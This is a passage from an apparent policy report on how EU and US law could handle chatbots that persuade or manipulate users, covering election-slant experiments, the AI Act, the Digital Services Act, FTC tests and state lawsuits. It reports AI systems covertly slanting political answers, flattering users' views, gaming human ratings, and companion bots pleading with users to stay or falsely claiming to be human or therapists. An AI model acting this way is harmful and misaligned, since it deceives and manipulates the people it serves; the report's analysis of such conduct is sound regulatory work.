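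Users of the slanted chatbot were slightly more likely than the control group to call their chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, although they sent about as many messages. This suggests a mild commercial penalty for slant.

The experiment probably understates what a determined company could do. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and told it to be subtle, whereas a company could train a model to persuade or could choose which sources it cites. If users asked about an election themselves, the chatbot also wouldn't need to wait for a chance to bring it up. But Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few people have firm opinions, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

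Questions about elections are a small part of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when elections or voting came up in 0.51% of US conversations with Claude and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. At a rate of 0.51%, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss elections or voting about once every 20 weeks. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* also found that people mostly seek information from Claude, not recommendations.

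### From a trial to an election

Suppose ten million people vote in a two-candidate election, and one candidate's campaign runs a persuasive chatbot. The table shows estimates of how many votes the chatbot might change under one cautious and one generous set of assumptions.

| Step | Cautious | Generous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voters who ask a chatbot about the election | 15%: 1,500,000 | 15%: 1,500,000 |
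| Those who have a long conversation with the campaign's chatbot | One in three: 500,000 | All: 1,500,000 |
| Those who switch to its candidate | 3 in 100: 15,000 | 10 in 100: 150,000 |
| Those who still support that candidate on polling day | One in three: 5,000 | One in three: 50,000 |
| Net gain after an opposing chatbot wins votes back | Half: 2,500 | No opponent: 50,000 |
| Change in the gap between the candidates | 5,000 votes, or 0.05 points | 100,000 votes, or 1 point |

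The last row doubles the number of voters because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other.

The 15% comes from Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, which reports a May 2026 poll of US registered voters who planned to seek political information from chatbots. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar figure, 13% of eligible voters, around Britain's 2024 election. The share could be higher, since 56% of US adults in Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) said they never used chatbots for political information, which leaves 44% who might do so at least occasionally.

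Any estimate of how many of these people would have a long conversation with a campaign's chatbot is a guess. Most would ask a general-purpose chatbot instead, so even the cautious figure of one in three may be much too high. The conversations would also need to last about as long as those in the trials, because a two-line answer contains few claims.

The next step treats a three-point shift on a rating scale as three voters in 100 changing sides, but the true number could be higher or lower. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the open argument moved people by about 12% of the scale's length but changed 21% of the hypothetical votes, probably because many people were near the middle. Few voters are undecided in a polarised presidential race, so a three-point shift there could change far fewer than three votes in 100.

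The share of the effect that lasts comes from the one-month follow-ups. If everyone talked to the chatbot the day before the election, almost none of the effect would fade and both results would roughly triple. If the opposing campaign's chatbot reached as many people and was equally persuasive, the net effect would be about zero.

A company that slants its own widely used chatbot may face no such opponent. If a fifth of the ten million voters use the chatbot and the 1-point estimate from the covert experiment holds for them, the slant would change 20,000 votes and move the gap by 40,000. The confidence interval is wide, so the real figure could be zero or several times as large. All these results would be too small to affect most elections, but large enough to decide a very close one.

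### Campaigns, companies and accidental slant

A campaign that uses a chatbot to win votes is the simplest case for a regulator, because nobody needs to prove the purpose of a party's chatbot. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations. Covert operators hide who they are, so finding them is harder than proving their purpose.

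A company could also deliberately slant a chatbot that people use for ordinary tasks. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. A subtler slant would be harder to notice in a single conversation, but Velez and colleagues point out that it can persuade people only if it appears in the chatbot's answers. Auditors could ask the same questions every week and look for a sudden change. To show that the slant was deliberate, they would also need the company's instructions, training records or internal messages.

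Slant can also be unintentional. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes models that add caveats to one side's claims or examine one side's ideas more harshly. Each answer may be defensible by itself, so detecting the bias requires comparing many answers to matching questions about left-wing and right-wing topics.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that models also shift their political stance towards the user's. This resembles the sycophancy that training on human ratings encourages. A chatbot that flatters conservatives and progressives equally could look neutral on average while confirming what each user already believed. An auditor who asks only neutrally worded questions would miss this shift.

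Even a clear recommendation can be hard to classify. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who wanted to keep a Republican out of the final round of a mayoral election. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman. This favored one candidate, but she had stated her goal and asked for strategic advice. Giving voters a wrong polling date is a clearer failure. On the eve of the US midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong as well as recommending candidates.

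### Rules for campaigns

The EU's regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, has applied in full since October 2025. It covers paid messages and messages produced as part of a campaign, if they come from political actors or are both likely and designed to influence a vote. Each advertisement needs a label and a notice that identifies the sponsor and discloses the spending. Advertisers may use personal data to target people online only with their explicit consent, and may not profile them using sensitive data such as political opinions.

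A party's persuasive chatbot would probably count as political advertising. But the regulation is written for fixed messages that a regulator can copy and inspect, and a chatbot writes a different one for every voter. A party would have to label the whole conversation, and a useful public record would need to include the chatbot's instructions. The limits on targeting may protect privacy, but the British experiments suggest they would do little to reduce persuasion, since personalisation added so little to it.

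It isn't clear how much the label would help either. Participants in the study by Lin and colleagues knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and it persuaded them anyway. Naming the sponsor might work better than naming the technology, since Velez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by DiGiuseppe and Robison which found that models persuade less when people perceive them as politically biased.

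The EU's AI Act also classes AI systems as high-risk if their intended purpose is to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. The category excludes tools that voters never encounter directly, such as software for planning a canvassing route. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and register the system in an EU database, but they don't have to avoid persuading people.

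Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider gives it. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because people ask it how to vote. A party that turns one into a tool for winning votes can take on the provider's duties itself. A company that secretly slants its chatbot would be unlikely to describe it as an election tool, so a regulator would have to prove the purpose from other evidence.

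These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). France will elect a president before then, in spring 2027. The Act's separate ban on certain kinds of manipulation has its own tests.

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* endorses a US Senate bill against knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. The bill addresses content such as faked videos, but it would do little about a chatbot that makes a long, one-sided and mostly accurate case for a candidate.

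### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that it had designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. By January 2027, OpenAI must begin to assess and reduce systemic risks from the service, including harm to electoral processes. These duties suit accidental slant better than a law about intentions does, because OpenAI must look for foreseeable effects whether or not it intended them.

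The designation may not cover every conversation, though. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that it is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many answers come from the model without a web search. The law also requires OpenAI to assess "related systems", and they think the chat function could qualify as one. If the Commission disagrees, the rules might cover an answer about a candidate only when ChatGPT searched the web for it.

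The designation also gives outsiders some access to data. Approved researchers can request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, and other researchers have a right to publicly accessible data on ChatGPT's interface. The right to public data may be less useful for a chatbot than for a social network, since most chatbot conversations are private. OpenAI must also publish a searchable record of the advertisements it shows.

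The election rules don't cover the hypothetical companion chatbot that begs its user to stay, because its plea isn't meant to influence a vote. The Digital Services Act requires designated services to assess risks to users' mental well-being. That duty could cover a similar plea from ChatGPT if its chat function counts as part of a designated service, but not one from a small companion app that the Commission hasn't designated.

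### The US order on ideological neutrality

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" and names diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as a threat to reliable AI (Fortune, 2025). Under the order, models should seek the truth and remain neutral between ideologies. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

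In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to put these principles into contracts. The order doesn't regulate the chatbots that companies offer to the public, but a company that sells the same model to the government and the public may prefer to train it once, to the government's standard. The order addresses intentional slant, so it fits a case like Grok's better than cases where the slant is accidental. Companies can disclose documents such as a model's instructions and test results to show that they comply.

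### Should the law require neutrality?

More than a billion people use chatbots supplied by a few companies, and they can't easily check the answers for slant. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if every campaign had equal access to the best models, the companies that build them could favor one side by deciding which positions the models can be used to argue for. Readers of a partisan newspaper, by contrast, all see the same front page and can compare it with a rival's. Supporters of a neutrality duty can reasonably argue that a service people treat as a neutral reference source should be neutral.

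Neutrality is hard to define. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it aims to treat opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. That works fairly well for a dispute about how high taxes should be, but less well when one side relies more on false claims, because a chatbot that corrects every error will correct that side more often. In a country with eight parties, someone must also decide which ones deserve equal treatment.

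If the state makes these decisions, it gains influence over what many people read about politics, including about the state itself. The US order shows how this could happen. It uses general language about truth and neutrality, but the government that wrote it also chose the example of an unacceptable ideology, and a later government could choose a different one. Companies that want federal contracts have a reason to guess what officials will dislike and avoid it, even if no official ever rejects a model.

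Anthropic published its bias tests four months after the order, while the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, was publicly accusing the company of pushing liberal ideology. The company says it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024. An outsider can't tell how much the political pressure affected its decisions, which is a drawback of letting officials judge neutrality. In the United States, requiring neutrality directly would also raise the question of whether the Constitution protects a chatbot's answers as speech.

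Disclosure rules give the state less power because officials don't have to approve any answer. Vargiu and Nai want companies to reveal what they optimise their models for in later training, and they expect future campaign rules to limit political outreach by AI. A law could also require companies to publish their chatbots' instructions and give independent researchers enough access to run their own tests. Researchers with different politics could then ask the chatbots different questions, and readers could see where their results differed.

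The evidence so far supports disclosure more than a neutrality duty. Covert slant had a small effect in the one long field experiment, and outside testing could detect much of it. A power to define neutral answers would be hard to take back from a government that misused it. However, publishing a chatbot's instructions wouldn't reveal a slant that came from its training. To find that, researchers would need to ask the model many matched questions, some while posing as users who have made their politics clear.

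## Existing bans on manipulation and deception

The EU and the United States can both act against a manipulative chatbot under laws that don't mention companion chatbots. In the EU, the main law is Article 5 of the AI Act, which prohibits certain kinds of manipulation by AI systems. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and every state has a similar law. These laws work fairly well against companies that lie about their products or cause grave injuries, but much less well against a companion chatbot that pleads with its user to stay.

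### What the AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) sets four conditions, and an authority must show that a case meets all of them:

- A company has placed the AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they wouldn't otherwise have made.
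- This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025) gives the fullest explanation of these terms. The Commission acknowledged in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

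Subliminal techniques, such as images flashed too quickly to notice, work below conscious awareness. Manipulative techniques undermine a person's free choice, typically by exploiting a psychological weakness or cognitive bias. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The ban also covers influence that people notice but can't control or resist.

The European Commission interprets "purposefully" to cover manipulative techniques that a system learns without anyone intending it to. One of the Commission's examples is a model that learns to game the human ratings used in its training, which is close to the usual explanation of sycophancy. However, the ban doesn't apply if the manipulation is incidental and the company took appropriate steps to prevent likely harm.

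OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how this could work. Staff had discussed the risk, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, so OpenAI would have had trouble arguing that it took appropriate steps. But it withdrew the update within days, and the Commission suggests that short-lived, reversible effects are less likely to count as significant harm.

Authorities normally assess how a technique would affect an average member of the group exposed to it, but if a system tailors its manipulation to individuals, they can consider its effect on particular people. This matters for models like those in Williams and colleagues' experiments, which behaved well with most simulated users but badly with a few susceptible ones.

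Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Relevant factors include how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the effect on each individual must be significant, so an authority can't add up trivial effects, such as one wasted minute for each of a million people.

The authority must also show a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. It can act before the harm happens. It asks whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took steps to prevent it. Harm caused by events in a user's life that the company couldn't know about doesn't count.

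Companies may experiment with manipulative techniques in the laboratory, because the Act exempts research done before a product reaches the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company that tries out five different goodbye messages on its customers can't rely on it.

### Who counts as vulnerable

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities that result from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A breach also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but the authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission reasons that people in these groups are already less able to protect themselves.

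The European Commission argues that loneliness isn't a specific social or economic situation under Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act because anyone can be lonely, although Article 5(1)(a) may still cover a system that exploits it. The distinction is awkward for companion chatbots. An authority could use Article 5(1)(b) to protect a lonely pensioner if the chatbot exploited a weakness that came with age, but not to protect a lonely 35-year-old who had just moved to a new city.

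Children have the strongest protection. One of the Commission's examples is a system that simulates human emotions with children in a way that fosters unhealthy attachment and manipulates how long they use it. The Commission also recommends a precautionary approach when the evidence about vulnerable groups is uncertain.

### The plea to stay under Article 5

In the invented example, the companion tells a woman that it gets lonely when she leaves and was just about to tell her something. This probably counts as a manipulative technique, since it plays on her guilt and curiosity. It may also be deceptive, since the company has no good grounds for saying that the software gets lonely.

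Material distortion is more doubtful. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, even the most effective reply kept people talking for only about 80 extra seconds, and most of those who stayed repeated that they were leaving. Their behavior looks more like politeness or curiosity than a substantially reduced ability to decide.

The biggest obstacle is showing significant harm. Twenty extra minutes on one evening is not a significant harm, but twenty minutes every evening adds up to about 120 hours a year, which could take time from her sleep or her friends. If the plea keeps her for only 80 seconds each evening, the total is about eight hours. An authority would need to know how the plea affects real users over months, which the experiments on goodbyes didn't measure.

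Article 5 probably wouldn't prohibit the plea by itself if the user is an adult. It might if the plea were part of a design that foreseeably made people dependent. If the user were 14, the authority would have a better case under Article 5(1)(b), but it would still have to show that significant harm was likely.

The guidelines' two examples of companion apps show how much depends on the consequences. Both apps imitate human emotions and keep users more engaged, so a company couldn't distinguish them by its design documents alone. The first makes users emotionally dependent, with possible harms that include suicidal behaviour, and the Commission uses it to illustrate the psychological harm the ban is meant to prevent. The second isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment, so it falls outside the ban.

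### Harm that builds up over months

In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, legal scholar Krook (2025) argues that the Act is unlikely to prevent the harm that conversations with a chatbot can do over a long period. A chatbot could reinforce a person's low mood over weeks, months or years, through conversations that each seem insignificant. Krook is mainly concerned with chatbots that people use for therapy, and thinks this harm can occur even when users know they are talking to software.

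The European Commission's guidelines partly answer this criticism. The Commission says that psychological harm may accumulate without being immediately apparent, so authorities should consider the cumulative effect of many actions. Short-term effects can become significant if they happen often. The Commission also says that the timing of harm, such as addiction-like behaviour, doesn't matter as long as the harm is reasonably likely.

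Krook accepts that the Act covers harm that accumulates, but the other conditions are difficult to meet. Suppose a man talks to a chatbot every evening for eight months about his failing career. The chatbot always sympathises and agrees that his colleagues are against him. He stops seeing friends and becomes depressed. An authority would struggle to find a single manipulative message, and the company would argue that his career had caused his depression.

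A better approach would be to treat the chatbot's trained tendency to agree as the technique and look for harm across many users. The guidelines seem to allow this, since they cover manipulation that a system learns in training and harm that hasn't happened yet. But an authority that relied on published research would have a weak case. In the year-long survey of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues, heavier early use had only a tiny indirect association with lower well-being. A company's own records might contain stronger evidence.

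Companies face the same uncertainty when they try to comply. Roeingh (2026) asks in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* how a provider can test for harm that may emerge only over time. He also points out that the AI Act wasn't designed for relationships between people and chatbots, a gap that the proposed KIDS Act is meant to fill for minors.

### Enforcement in Europe

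Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it took effect only on 2 August 2026. In a 2026 report on whether to revise the list of bans, the European Commission noted that member states were still designating the responsible authorities. Verdict reports that national authorities, the Commission's AI Office or the EU's data protection supervisor handle enforcement, depending on the system. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Commission also describes an online tool for complaints to the AI Office.

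The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so one with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €700,000. After an investigation, authorities can also require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, and the company generally has 15 working days to comply, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

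Because the fines are high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. Early enforcement has concerned other matters. Denmark's digital agency announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited practices, including some in the telemarketing industry. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on a case about incidents at AI laboratories, not the manipulation of users.

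In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million for violating data protection law, not for manipulation. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) explains that the authority objected to inadequate age checks, an insufficient legal basis for processing users' data, and a lack of openness about how the company used that data. The fine came more than two years after the authority ordered Replika, in February 2023, to stop processing Italian users' data. Yet these violations are much easier to prove than manipulation, since an inspector can quickly find out, for example, whether an app checks its users' ages.

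### Unfair and deceptive practices in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Unfairness and deception have separate tests, and a practice that meets either one is illegal. Neither test requires the FTC to prove that the company intended to harm or mislead anyone.

The FTC (1980) set out the test for unfairness in a letter to two senators. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The letter followed a dispute about the agency's power. In the 1970s the FTC had alarmed Congress by using the unfairness ban against practices it thought violated public policy. The FTC later called this a misuse of its authority, and in 1994 Congress wrote the narrower test into the statute.

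Substantial injury usually means losing money or facing a risk to health or safety. Emotional harm doesn't ordinarily count, but the FTC left room for extreme cases with clearly demonstrated tangible injury, which it compared to debt collectors harassing people with late-night phone calls. A small harm to many people can also be substantial. US law is broader here than the EU's guidelines, which require a significant effect on each person.

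Under the FTC's test, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something likely to affect their choices about the product. If the company targets a particular group, such as teenagers, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The FTC doesn't need separate proof of injury, because it treats injury as likely whenever the misleading point is material.

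### The plea to stay under US law

If the plea in the invented example kept a million people chatting for 80 seconds each, together they would lose about 22,000 hours. The FTC could argue that this is a small harm to many people, but it would first have to show that time spent chatting is an injury. Someone who paid for a companion chatbot may not feel injured by an extra minute of conversation.

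The FTC has a stronger case when harms are compared with benefits. Companions can relieve loneliness, but the FTC would weigh the plea rather than the whole product, and at least one companion app does not use such pleas.

It is harder to show that users couldn't have avoided the injury, because they could have closed the app. In one case the FTC cites, a dance studio's teams of salesmen refused to let customers leave the room until they had signed a contract. A chatbot can't physically stop users from leaving. The FTC has also acted against sellers who exploited people with little power to resist, for example by promoting fake cures to seriously ill cancer patients. It could make a similar argument about severely dependent users, but it reserves this power for practices that are close to coercion and cause significant injury.

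The deception test suits the plea better. "I get lonely" is a weak basis for a case, because the company would reply that reasonable adults know software has no feelings. The claim that the chatbot was just about to tell her something is a stronger basis. A language model composes its reply when the user writes to it, so the chatbot probably had nothing to tell her unless the company had stored a message. The claim is also material if it makes people stay, as such hints did in the experiments. It is unclear whether the FTC would spend its resources on a misleading goodbye.

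Role-play complicates the deception test. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, describes asking Character.AI's chatbots in November 2026 whether they were human. One playing Oscar Wilde replied that it was "quite human, I assure you". A reasonable adult wouldn't believe that. But according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), other characters present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. A user in distress could more easily believe such a claim and act on it.

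### The FTC's inquiries

Three organisations complained to the FTC about Luka in January 2025. According to Mills, they accused the company of deceptive marketing, including fake testimonials, and of manipulative sales tactics that took advantage of vulnerable users. These allegations don't oblige the FTC to investigate, and Mills, writing 19 months later, mentions no response from the agency.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop characters, and how they test for harm to children and teenagers. The orders are part of a study and didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Such studies usually lead to a public report, but the FTC can also use what it learns in later cases. A similar study of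 social media and video companies took almost four years, so this one could also take a long time.

### The states' cases against OpenAI

State attorneys general have been more active. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). All of these states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

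The eight states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) also reports the allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to simulate human compassion so that people would spend more time with it. Iowa's attorney general accused the company of lying about safety while ChatGPT was "pretending to be their fake friend". The suits rely on state consumer protection laws, and prosecutors say OpenAI recklessly pursued profit, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

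OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It also said it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. The eight cases are less than two months old, and their claims are still unproven.

The claims about safety statements will probably be easier to prove than those about design, because the states can compare what OpenAI told the public with what its staff knew at the time. To prove the design claims, they need to link the chatbot's general tendency to agree with users to particular injuries. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode could help them, because the company admitted releasing the model despite its testers' doubts. But using that account against OpenAI could also lead other companies to publish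 less about their mistakes.

The states have reason to think this approach can work. They won $942 million from Meta using similar consumer protection claims. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the new suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. But 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, far more than have sued OpenAI.

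### The states and Character.AI

Several states began investigating Character.AI after a 2024 suit in which a family blamed its chatbots for a child's suicide. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Texas began investigating in March whether the company had deceptively offered mental health services to children. The company has since gone bankrupt.

On 14 October 2026, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy case. According to the Illinois Attorney General, the states' investigation had identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. The company has voluntarily restricted minors' access to some chatbot features, but the states worry that a buyer could reverse this. They are also concerned about who will get the company's records of private conversations, which include users' accounts of their mental health and relationships. They have asked for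 protections in any sale and reserved the right to challenge it.

States can still enforce consumer protection law against a bankrupt company, but they generally have to wait alongside other creditors to collect money. A case that takes two years to build can therefore end with little left to recover, though the states can try to bind whoever buys the product.

### How the two approaches compare

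| | EU AI Act, Article 5 | FTC Act | State consumer protection laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the authority must prove | A banned technique or exploited vulnerability, distorted behaviour, likely significant harm and a plausible link between them | Unfairness: substantial, unavoidable injury that benefits don't outweigh. Deception: a material point likely to mislead | Usually similar to the FTC Act, with differences between states |
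| Intent | Not required, but preventive measures can excuse incidental manipulation | Not required | Usually not required, though some states require it for penalties |
| Main remedies | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover; correction, withdrawal or recall | Orders to change the practice; limited power to obtain money | Court orders, and in most states a penalty for each violation |
| Speed so far | Enforceable only since August 2026 | No known result from the January 2025 Replika complaint | About two years from the start of the Character.AI investigation to the bankruptcy filing |

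The EU has stronger penalties than the US, but an authority must prove more to impose them. The US deception test requires the least proof, because an authority does not have to prove harm separately, but it covers only misleading conduct. For example, a chatbot that truthfully told users "your subscription pays for my servers, so please stay" might pressure them without deceiving them.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of recovering money for consumers in court. States can usually seek penalties for a first violation, which helps explain why they have brought the large cases.

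EU consumer law has its own ban on misleading and aggressive practices, which does not require significant harm. The ban may therefore be more useful than Article 5 against minor pressure from chatbots, although a pending proposal would replace it.

### Is existing law enough?

In late 2025, the privacy group EPIC and three former federal officials published a guide to using existing law against chatbots that harm children. EPIC says regulators don't have to wait for chatbot-specific laws. The guide covers the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, as well as laws on children's data and targeted advertising. The later suits against OpenAI support the claim that attorneys general can act now, although the suits don't yet show that attorneys general can win.

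General laws also have an advantage over detailed ones because companies can't escape them by making a small change to a product. When Congress created the FTC in 1914, it decided against listing unfair practices because the task would be endless. A law that banned only the five goodbye tactics tested by De Freitas and colleagues might not cover a sixth tactic.

But EPIC also promotes a new chatbot bill, which more than 70 organisations have endorsed. Regulators can use existing law against the worst cases while legislators set clearer rules for the rest. EPIC's bill would make companies liable for injuries and limit how they use conversations for advertising. An attorney general can't easily achieve either through individual lawsuits. A settlement also binds only the company that signs it, so other companies have to guess what it means for them.

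New state laws may strengthen the existing federal ban on unfair practices. The FTC can use established public policy as evidence that a practice injures consumers, provided that the policy is clear and widely shared. If enough states prohibit the same chatbot practice, the FTC could cite their laws, although Congress has barred it from making public policy the main basis for finding a practice unfair.

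Existing law seems adequate for false safety claims, chatbots that pose as therapists, and serious injuries that a company could have foreseen. It isn't adequate for mild pressure on adults, because an authority would have to spend years proving a harm that researchers haven't yet measured well. A ban on chatbots pleading with users to stay would remove the need for that proof, but it would also prohibit harmless pleas.

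## Rules against dark patterns and addictive features

Rules on dark patterns target the design of a product, so an authority can enforce them without proving that anyone suffered significant harm. The EU already has such a rule in Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but it does not cover most chatbots. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a much broader law, the Digital Fairness Act. It would ban ten dark patterns outright and require companies to provide an off switch for addictive features, including some kinds of AI companionship. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can still amend or reject the proposal.

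### Why Article 25 leaves out most chatbots

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It names three practices on which the European Commission may issue guidance: making one choice more prominent than another, asking again for a decision the user has already made, and making a service harder to leave than to join. A companion chatbot that answers "I have to go" with a plea to stay comes close to the second practice, because it asks the user to reconsider a decision to leave.

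But the Act defines an online platform as a service that stores what its users post and distributes it to the public, as a social network or a marketplace does. Most chatbots aren't platforms, because they answer one person in private. An app on which users publish characters for others to chat with might be a platform, though it's unclear whether the rules for platforms would cover the private chats too. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, but that doesn't bring it under Article 25, which covers platforms and not search engines. The Act also exempts small companies from this article, roughly those with fewer than 50 staff and up to €10 million in turnover.

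Even on a platform, Article 25 doesn't apply to practices already covered by data protection law or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general ban on misleading and aggressive treatment of consumers. This exception is large because the directive covers much of what a company might do to keep or charge a customer. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls the result a gap that lawmakers left on purpose.

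The Digital Services Act can still affect addictive design on the largest services. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that in February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding against a short-video platform over infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission would not investigate a small companion app in this way.

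### A general ban on manipulative interfaces

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would turn the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive into a regulation, which applies directly instead of through 27 national laws. It would also add new rules on dark patterns, addictive design and several other practices.

Article 10 contains the general ban. It would forbid traders to design, organise or operate an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording closely follows Article 25, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, whatever its business model. A start-up with ten employees and one companion app would have to comply.

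Article 3(3) of the proposal makes continuing to use a service a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that consumer law protects from unfair influence. A chatbot's plea to stay can therefore affect "economic behaviour" even though the user buys nothing. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that this writes into law an interpretation that had already developed under the old directive.

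This change would make the existing experiments much more useful as evidence. The extra seconds that people stayed in the trials by De Freitas and colleagues are good evidence that a plea affects the decision to keep chatting, but weak evidence of the significant harm that the AI Act's ban on manipulation requires.

A company could still contest the case by arguing that the word "otherwise" in Article 10 makes deception and manipulation two forms of material distortion. Under the old directive, materially distorting behaviour means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, and the Commission says it is carrying over the directive's substance. On that argument, an authority would always have to prove some impairment, and someone who stays for another minute out of politeness may not be impaired.

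The company might also argue that a sentence written by its model is content, while Article 10 concerns interfaces. This argument looks weak if the new law uses the Digital Services Act's definition of an interface, which covers any software, including apps. In a chatbot, the conversation is most of what the user interacts with. Lawmakers could settle the point by adding a sentence to the final text, and would be wise to do so.

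The new rules also apply only "to the extent that such practices qualify as B2C commercial practices", meaning practices connected with selling or supplying something to consumers. Months before the proposal, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) had called for a definition that covered all of a company's interactions with consumers. The narrower definition probably covers a paid companion app's efforts to keep subscribers attached, because those efforts are part of supplying the service. A company offering a free chatbot with no advertising could more easily argue that the rules do not apply.

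### When loneliness counts as vulnerability

The normal test in consumer law is how a practice affects an average consumer. If a practice targets particularly vulnerable people, an authority can judge it from those people's point of view, which makes unfairness easier to show. The old directive covered vulnerability caused by "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Article 5(3) of the proposal lists disability, age and credulity, and adds any specific "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment".

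Sibony and colleagues welcome this as recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances, not only from belonging to a category. It could help the lonely 35-year-old who has just moved to a new city, whom the AI Act's protection for vulnerable groups would leave out, but only if his loneliness were severe enough to impair his judgement. That standard might well cover someone recently bereaved, though probably not someone having a bad week.

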